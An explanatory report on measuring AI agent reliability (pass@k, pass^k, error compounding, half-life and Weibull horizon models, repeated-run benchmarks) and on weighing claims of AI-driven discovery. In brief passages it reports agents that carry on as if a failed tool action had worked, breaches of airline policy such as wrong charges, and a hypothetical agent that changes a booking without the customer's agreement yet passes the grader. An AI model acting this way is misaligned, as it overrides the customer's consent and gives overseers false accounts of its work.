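# How Reliable AI Agents Are, and How Far to Believe Claims of AI-Driven Scientific Discovery

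## Basic terms for agents, success rates and discovery claims

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that runs in a loop, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers, and researchers have used them on open problems in mathematics and the natural sciences. People disagree about how reliably agents finish such work and how much evidence supports announcements that an AI system has made a scientific discovery. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous wording, since "the agent succeeds 70% of the time" and "the AI discovered it" can each mean several things, and each meaning needs different evidence.

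### One agent, one request

Suppose a customer with an economy ticket writes to an airline and asks to fly home on Thursday instead of Wednesday. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on requests like this, using a mock airline with a booking database and a written policy. The policy's rules determine what a good agent does next.

A language model can only write text, so it cannot open the booking database itself. The harness (some writers say scaffold) is the ordinary software that connects the two. It sends the model the airline's policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, here `get_reservation_details`, and gives the reservation number. The harness runs the lookup and adds the booking record to the model's input. The model then makes a second call to search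 for Thursday flights.

Then the agent has to write to the customer. The policy requires it to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before it changes the booking. It must also ask which card should cover any difference in price. Once the customer agrees, the model calls `update_reservation_flights`, the harness carries out the call, and the database holds a Thursday booking.

All of this would have been wrong if the record had listed the ticket as basic economy, because the policy forbids changing the flights on those tickets. The booking software does not enforce that rule, so an agent that overlooked it would make the same calls, get no error message and send the customer the same confirmation.

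The grader is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. In τ-bench, it is a program that compares the final state of the database with the state the test's designers worked out beforehand, and checks the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for. An agent that tells the customer "Your flight has been changed" fails if the database still shows the old flight. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists two other kinds of grader. A second language model can judge open-ended work, though testers have to keep comparing its verdicts with people's. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive.

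Graders sometimes wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would pass if it changed the booking without waiting for the customer to agree, because the database would still end up in the right state. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though this served the customer better than the answer the grader expected.

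A score also depends on both the model and the harness. If the harness left the policy out of the instructions, the model would not know the rules for basic economy tickets, and its score would fall even though the model had not changed.

### Three ways to count successes

An agent that gets the Thursday request right may get it wrong an hour later. Models generate text partly at random, customers phrase the same request differently, and a small difference early on can change the rest of the conversation. Testers therefore run each task several times. The table shows invented results for agent A on ten tasks, with three runs each.

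| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change a flight date | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| 2. Add a checked bag | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| 3. Cancel within 24 hours of booking | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| 4. Book a one-way trip | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| 5. Upgrade the cabin | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| 6. Correct a passenger's name | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| 7. Refuse a change to a basic economy ticket | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
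| 8. Compensate for a delay | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| 9. Book for four people with two means of payment | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
| 10. Rebook three trips in one conversation | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Agent A succeeded in 21 of 30 runs, so its pass@1 is 70%. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. In the same runs, Agent A solved every task but the last at least once, so its pass@3 is 90%. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced to measure consistency, is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. Agent A succeeded in all three attempts on only the first four tasks, so its pass^3 is 40%.

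Testers often run a task more times than the k they want to report. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 2, there are three possible pairs of runs for the cabin upgrade task. Both runs succeeded in only one of them, so the task contributes one third to pass^2. Over all ten tasks, pass^2 is about 53% and pass@2 is about 87%.

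For a single task with a known success rate, pass^k can be calculated without repeated runs. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt, which has a chance of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. The calculation fails when the success rate is an average over easy and hard tasks. Agent A's pass@1 is 70%, and 0.7³ is 34%, but its pass^3 is 40%. If agent B always succeeds on seven of the tasks and always fails on the other three, its pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 70%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts tests of this type to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to measure consistency. The ratio is about 0.57 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

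However, a row of three passes in a table like this one is weak evidence that the agent has mastered the task. An agent that succeeds half the time will still pass all three runs one time in eight.

### Average success and reliability

Agents A and B have the same average, but an airline would have good reason to prefer B. Its staff could soon learn which three kinds of request B gets wrong and handle those themselves. A handles five kinds of request inconsistently, so a successful upgrade yesterday would be of little help in predicting whether one will work today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means limits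 on the damage when something goes wrong. An average success rate also omits how much damage the failures do. Agent A's failures would take up some staff time if they were all refusals, but would do much more harm if they were cancelled holidays.

Reliability in this sense does not replace average success, because an agent that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent but useless.

How much the difference matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay on the same research, that tools that assist a person get a "discount" on reliability because someone reviews what they produce. Suppose the airline receives 1,000 requests a day and the agent handles 95% of them correctly. If a clerk reviews every change and catches nine errors in ten, five mistakes a day reach customers. If the agent acts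 unattended, all fifty do, and a passenger may be the first to notice one. But the clerk has to read all 1,000 changes, and if checking a change takes as long as making it, the agent has saved no labour. For high-stakes unattended work, Rabanser and his colleagues judge that agents would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unreliability stopped being an issue. At this airline, that would mean between one failure a day and one every hundred days.

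Checking also changes which figure is more useful. Where a check is easy and trustworthy, and failed attempts do no harm, an operator can run agent A three times and keep a run that passes, so the 90% matters more than the 70%. Without such a check, the operator doesn't know which run to keep. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof (one written in a language such as Lean). A thousand failed attempts then waste only computing time, and one success is enough. An agent too erratic to be trusted with bookings could still find a valid proof, so finding one is weak evidence that the agent would handle bookings well.

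### The four assertions in a discovery claim

A discovery claim is a statement that an AI system found something correct, new and important, with a stated degree of independence from people. Any of these four assertions can be false even if the other three are true.

Suppose a company announces that its agent, working alone, has proved a conjecture about networks open since 1974. The company publishes the proof in Lean, and the proof passes the computer check.

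The check is very strong evidence that the formal statement in the file follows from the stated axioms and definitions. It doesn't show that the formal statement correctly expresses the 1974 conjecture. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, stresses this distinction. Suppose the conjecture is that every network of a certain kind contains a certain pattern. If the formal definition of that kind is so strict that no network meets it, the statement is true simply because there are no such networks, and a proof may take one line. The computer would accept the proof, and a mathematician would have to read the definitions to notice the error.

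An ordinary written proof needs other checks. It might reduce the conjecture to 4,096 small cases and leave those to a computer. If the reduction is wrong, even a flawless computation proves nothing about the conjecture. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, therefore rate how well the reasoning was checked separately from how well the computation was checked, and rate the whole proof by its weakest essential part.

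Even when a theorem's definitions are right and its proof is sound, the result may not be new. It may already appear under a different name in, say, a doctoral thesis from 1991, and checking the proof in Lean would not reveal this. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI work on the problems of Paul Erdős, and the news site The Decoder reports two of his cautions about it. People have announced results as new because their literature searches missed earlier publications. A problem's age is also a poor guide to its difficulty, because mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier ones. Mathematicians may have spent fifty years failing to solve a problem listed as "open since 1974", or hardly any of them may have tried.

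That second caution concerns importance, which no computer check can settle. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has assembled open conjectures as a test for AI systems, notes that a solution to an open problem may contain no significant new ideas, since many solutions recombine known techniques. Specialists have to judge what a result changes in their field, and they may take a while to agree.

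The announcement also claims that the agent was "working alone". Suppose we learn from the agent's logs that a mathematician at the company picked the conjecture, proposed the key reduction and twice steered the agent away from a dead end. This claim would then be false, even if the theorem were correct, new and important. Tian and Narayanan grade human and machine involvement at each stage of the work. At the first stage, a person may pose the exact question, the AI may reshape it, or the AI may originate it. At the next, a person may send a single prompt, work through a long exchange with the model, or build an automated search around it. They also ask separately who verified the argument and who wrote it up. A person who checks a lemma that the AI supplied counts as its verifier but not its source.

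Such grading is needed because "autonomous" has no agreed meaning. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes a top level of autonomy at which the agent may run experiments for days, but people still supply the research idea, steer the work, verify the results and decide what is worth publishing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that when people supervised a joint discovery, a sceptic can always credit it to them and call the AI their tool.

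Even if all four assertions hold, nobody outside the company knows how often the agent fails. It may have tried only this conjecture, or five hundred others as well. A success rate cannot be calculated from a discovery without a count of failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to consider the computing resources, human interventions and review history along with the proof.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

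Theory takes the least effort to produce of any kind of evidence about agents. A researcher can assume a chance of error at each step and derive how success falls as tasks grow longer, but only measurement can show whether real agents fit the assumption. Tests that repeat the same task show how consistent a given model and harness are on the tasks in the test. Other tests measure an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons are good for comparing models over time, and they apply to work that resembles the test tasks. All these scores depend on the tasks and graders, so audits look for broken tasks and wrong verdicts. An audit can show that a score is too high or too low, often without showing what the right score would be.

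Field studies cover agents doing real jobs among colleagues, customers and reviewers. They come closest to what an employer wants to know, but the agent's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's.

Controlled tests of AI on research tasks produce a success rate because the testers choose the tasks beforehand and count the failures. Discovery claims lack the denominator for such a rate, which is the total number of attempts. However, the tests can only include tasks that are well defined enough to grade, and much research is not. A well-documented discovery shows that a system could do something at least once, with whatever help it had. AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. They can see work that outsiders can't, but they choose what to count and have a commercial interest in the result. Forecasts are evidence of what informed people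 expect and assume. A forecast that months-long research projects will soon run without people is not evidence that any do now.

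## The theory of how errors add up over long tasks

An agent's task is a chain of steps, and any step can go wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed about 2,500 agent runs from three standard tests. The runs averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on command-line work, and some took as many as 200.

The simplest theory of how often an agent finishes a long task assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and that a single failed step fails the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

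| Success per step | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would finish the 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. People usually cite this result as bad news about agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same equation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Solving it for n, the number of steps, gives the length of task an agent can complete with success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). At a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps for the 99% agent and 693 steps for the 99.9% agent. The two agents would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks about ten times as long.

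### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit, because one step may be a mouse click and another may be writing a whole program. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. As with radioactive decay, a constant rate gives each agent a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon, T50. Under this model, an agent completes half of all tasks of length T50 and a quarter of those twice as long. In general, its success rate at length t is 2^(−t/T50).

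To find the horizon for another success rate q, set 2^(−t/T50) equal to q and solve for t:

t = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 80% the ratio of logarithms is 0.322, and for q = 99% it is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Each further nine divides the horizon by ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be about one minute. (Ord's paper prints the same fraction, 1/70, for 99% and 99.9%. The second should be about 1/700.)

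Ord tested the idea on data from METR, a research non-profit that had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and run agents on the same tasks. His curve fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Ord also noted a more mundane explanation, that the human data pooled people of different ability, and the success rate of a mixed group declines more slowly than that of any of its members.

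### Mistakes that agents catch

The assumption that one failed step fails the task is too pessimistic for an agent that can reread its work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten before they do harm. Then 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate on a 100-step task is 90% instead of 37%. In general, with an error rate e per step and a catch rate c, the success rate over n steps is (1 − e(1 − c))^n.

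An agent's error rate and the share of its errors that it catches have to be measured, because theory doesn't determine either. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and catches 90% of its errors has the same success rate, at every task length, as one that makes an error on 0.1% of steps and catches none. Counting completed tasks can't distinguish the two, so someone has to examine the steps within each run.

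In studies, how well agents recover from a mistake depends a good deal on whether anything signals it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after long trial and error. They were worse at keeping track of details when no error message prompted them. An airline's booking agent likewise gets no error message when it changes a basic economy ticket against policy, because the booking software accepts the change.

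In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such silent mistakes in agents that operate a desktop computer. They traced each of 619 failed runs by six agents to the step that caused the failure, such as reading a quantity wrongly and then using it in an order. The median mistake took 17 steps to become evident. They then restored the computer to its state at the mistake, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue without a warning.

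The agents seldom noticed their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, recognising 44% of them when it resumed five steps later, while the other five agents stayed below 33% at every distance. Full recovery was even rarer. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate, at 25.5% with three tries at each case. Agents that did well on ordinary tasks were not necessarily good at noticing their mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved 67% of a related set of tasks from a clean start, given three tries, but noticed at most 18.5% of its own mistakes. Runs in which the agent recognised the problem succeeded only slightly more often than the rest (15.6% against 12.2%), because agents often identified a mistake but left its consequences in place.

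The 44% figure is not a valid catch rate for the formula, because Hu and colleagues drew their cases from failed runs and counted only mistakes that the agent had not undone. The true catch rate, which would include mistakes the agent fixed on its own, could be much higher. The study does show that a mistake which gets past an agent at first will probably stay in the work.

Some mistakes, such as an email sent in error, also can't be undone by the time anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists two recent benchmarks, UndoBench and LIMBO, that score how well an agent recovers by checking against a record of the effects it has already committed.

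### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The assumption of a constant error rate can also fail because the rate rises as the task goes on. A language model reads the record of its earlier steps before taking the next one, and that record gets longer and may contain errors.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. The researchers first tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns,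 the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been 99% on every turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. In both large and small models, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that training teaches a model to continue a text the way it began, so a model is more likely to make an error when the text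 already contains many.

The two effects make the p^n model wrong in different ways. Because accuracy declines with length, the p^n model overestimates success even for a run with no mistakes so far. If the error rate climbed evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 1.9% at the hundredth, a tester who extrapolated from the first step would predict 90% success, but the agent would achieve 37%. Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so it doesn't change the success rate on tasks where one mistake is fatal. It matters when a mistake could still be repaired, because the agent that has to repair it is now more likely to err again, which reduces the benefit of catching errors.

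These results are for models from 2025, some of which already showed no self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 models in early turns but made them reach their text length limit sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often did the check incorrectly, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

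In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176. If its error rate was constant, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. That rate can't be assumed to hold for booking flights or writing software, where a step can fail in many more ways. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though this relied on their own interpretation of each case.

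A later experiment suggests that a single step has several error rates. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separated three things a model must do over a run of hundreds of steps: recognise whether it has seen a record before, process the current record, and keep a counter. Errors in recognising duplicates rose as the run went on, errors in processing stayed roughly level, and the counter never failed. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each step, however, made the counter fail in every run. How fast errors build up may therefore depend on how much the task relies on recalling much earlier steps and on what the harness adds to the model's input.

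### Tasks of uneven difficulty

So far, n has been the number of steps within one attempt. Over repeated attempts, pass^k need not equal pass@1 to the power k when some tasks are harder than others, as agents A and B showed. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models and found systematic departures from that equality.

Agents with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a pass^3 of 21.6%, while one that always succeeds on 60 tasks in 100 and always fails on the other 40 has a pass^3 of 60%. When attempts are independent, pass^k is the average across tasks of each task's success rate raised to the power k. This average is never lower than pass@1 raised to the power k, and the two are equal only when the agent has the same success rate on every task. For k = 2, the difference between them is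 the variance of the success rates across tasks.

Real tasks that take humans the same time seem to differ in how hard they are for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's repeated runs, in which an agent attempts the same task several times. If the agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

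Unevenness also makes it unreliable to infer the hazard rate from a horizon curve. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant rate, after new fits to METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull. On this curve, success at length t is 2^(−(t/T50)^a). When a = 1, this is the half-life model, and when a is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The fits gave values of a of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

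*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's original proposal, is the basis for a third curve. It likens task length to a chess rating, so a longer task is like a stronger opponent rather than a longer chain of steps. Taken literally, this gives a success rate of T50/(T50 + t), where t is the task's length and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

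| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Rating | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull, a = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |

The curves meet at a 50% success rate by construction and differ most at 99%, the kind of rate that unattended work needs. It is unclear from METR's data which curve is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

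A good Weibull fit also doesn't show that the risk falls within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Combined into a single curve, the results would show a 28% risk of failure in the first hour and a 7% risk in the tenth, although the risk never changes within any task. The risk appears to fall because, by the tenth hour, the agent has already failed nearly all the tasks with the one-hour half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of the Weibull or METR type can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

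Running an agent on the same tasks more than once can help show whether its risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant within each task, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a task as in one run at a task twice as long. This holds even when tasks have different half-lives, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. So pass^2 (success in both of two runs) on one-hour tasks should equal pass@1 (success in a single run) on two-hour tasks. A lower pass^2 suggests that the risk falls as a task goes on, and a higher one suggests that it rises.

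When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no agent showed a clearly falling risk. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models showed signs of a rising risk. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people directly. The identity behind the test is easy to verify, but its application is less secure because this is a single-author preprint and its assumptions about the mix of tasks cannot be checked from the data. An apparently rising risk might just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To distinguish this from a real rise in risk, Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

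## Tests that run the same task many times

Running a task many times shows whether an agent can do it every time or only sometimes. Since Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, researchers have applied it to business records, desktop software and personal errands, running each task up to 20 times.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a test of 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance and two internal help desks. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated person, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. Code then checks the records, and the attempt fails if the agent missed a required change or made one it shouldn't have. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

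Claude Opus 5 had the best average, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it completed 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but 10.9% every time, so it would be dependable on only about one task in nine unless someone checked each attempt.

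An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass 20 times in a row only 12% of the time, so a perfect record over Thinkingbox's 20 runs is much better evidence of mastery than three passes out of three. Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated person, though. The opening request is always the same, but a language model writes the later replies, which can differ.

The same gap appears in desktop computer tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times.

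*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on personal errands. Its 100 tasks are modelled on more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. In one, the agent has to pick a restaurant that four people can all reach, afford and eat at. The agent works from the user's files (typically 188 of them), some of which are out of date. The researchers ran each task three times with every combination of 12 models, five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, except that one model did not run in one harness. This gave 53,100 runs.

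GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time, and in all three 48.8% of the time. If its chance of success were 62.5% on every task, it would have succeeded in all three half as often (0.625³ = 24.4%). The table compares the two cases.

| Result of three attempts | If every task were equally hard | GPT-6 Astra in ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
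| All succeed | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Some succeed | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| None succeed | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra's failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks. About two thirds of its failed attempts came from sets of three in which it failed every time. In about a quarter of the sets, however, the result varied between attempts. The figures average over harnesses and effort levels, so Astra may be able to do a task in one harness that it always failed in another.

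Models with almost the same average can differ in how often they repeat a success. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49.3% and Meta's Muse Wonder Full averaged 48.7%. Claude succeeded in all three attempts on 32.3% of the sets, and Muse did so on 24.3%.

### Why an agent succeeds and then fails

Switching off the randomness in a model's output does not necessarily make an agent reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three smaller open models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still failed some tasks that they had completed in another run.

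When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by about four points, which could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5 was unaffected.

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than Claude or Kimi. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, while Claude's rose by six points and Kimi's by less than three. In another experiment, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and let the agent try again, up to five times. Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 63.4% with these explanations, but only to 49.6% when the agent could retry but was told only that it had failed.

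These gains are partly artificial, because the researchers took the clarifications from the grading scripts and so told the agents how they would be graded. But the gains also suggest that some apparent unreliability comes from ambiguity in the task. If an instruction has two sensible readings and the grading script accepts only one, an agent that alternates between them will look erratic, though in a real job it could ask which reading was meant.

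In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their most prominent symptom. In about 80% of them, on average across models, the agent did not recover after a tool returned an error, a search found nothing or a condition for an action was not met. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent's change to a record went through but was wrong. These labels describe the failures seen in the logs but do not establish their cause.

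Failure rates also depended on the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at the retail tasks and 8% of attempts at the car insurance tasks, so a business that relied on a trial in a neighbouring field could badly misjudge how well an agent would do in its own.

### The twelve measures in the Princeton study

An agent that completes a task every time may still fail when a customer words the request differently, and it may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton developed twelve measures to cover such problems, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be deadly. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

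| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's |
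| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread of cost, time and similar quantities between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools sometimes fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
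| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
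| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks that had one |

If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and 2p − 1 is 0.6, which squared gives an outcome consistency of 0.36 on that task. Three successes in five give 0.04, while five or none give 1. A single failure in five runs thus lowers the score from 1 to 0.36. For the invented airline agents introduced earlier, outcome consistency is about 0.56 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

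An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 for outcome consistency over five runs instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so outcome consistency means little without the success rate.

The version of the study published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, corrects an error in an earlier preprint's calculation of outcome consistency. Press reports that quote the preprint may therefore give outdated figures.

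The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed users to change it.

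The researchers then made conditions harder. GPT-4o reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Software made tool calls fail with 20% probability, through problems such as timeouts and server errors. It also changed data formats, such as rewriting a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the logs for broken rules.

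### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Calibration improved noticeably. Early models often expressed high confidence in work that was wrong, while recent ones, especially Claude models, gave confidence estimates closer to their real success rates. Every model was still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Safety improved too, as the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

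Discrimination did not clearly improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. A well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. On τ-bench, discrimination improved in recent models from a very low level, but for most models, discarding the results they were least confident in still worked no better than discarding results at random.

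Consistency barely improved. Agents tended to use similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The group suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

In the robustness tests, most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some became much less accurate when a user reworded a request, particularly on GAIA. The group's explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may run a completely different web search.

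The good result for tool failures is hard to reconcile with Thinkingbox, where most failed runs involved an agent that did not recover from a tool problem. One reason may be that the Princeton faults were mild. In the group's published pseudocode, the software that causes a fault also tries up to three times to clear it, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiments followed that code, the agent would have had to handle a failure in only about 2% of tool calls. The faults were also temporary, so trying again would often be enough, whereas an agent whose search finds nothing because it has the wrong customer needs to change its plan.

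### Harnesses, safety failures and grading in ShellBench

Changing the model made far more difference in ShellBench than changing the harness. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The harness still mattered for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code and at least 62.6% in each of the other four harnesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times in a row more often in Codex (54.7%) than in Claude Code (37.7%). Koc and colleagues attribute 16.5% of the variation in scores among the five best models to the harness, compared with less than half a percent among all the models that ran in every harness.

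Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first among the harnesses by 0.01 percentage points. When they rescored the runs without the requirements to name sources and avoid outdated information, Codex came first. The ranking of the top four harnesses is therefore close to meaningless.

Those requirements also lower the pass rates. The restaurant task requires the agent to name the files behind its decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they did not name the required files. A user would mind a missing file name much less than being sent to a closed restaurant. Without the two kinds of requirement, Astra's average rises from 62.5% to 74.7%.

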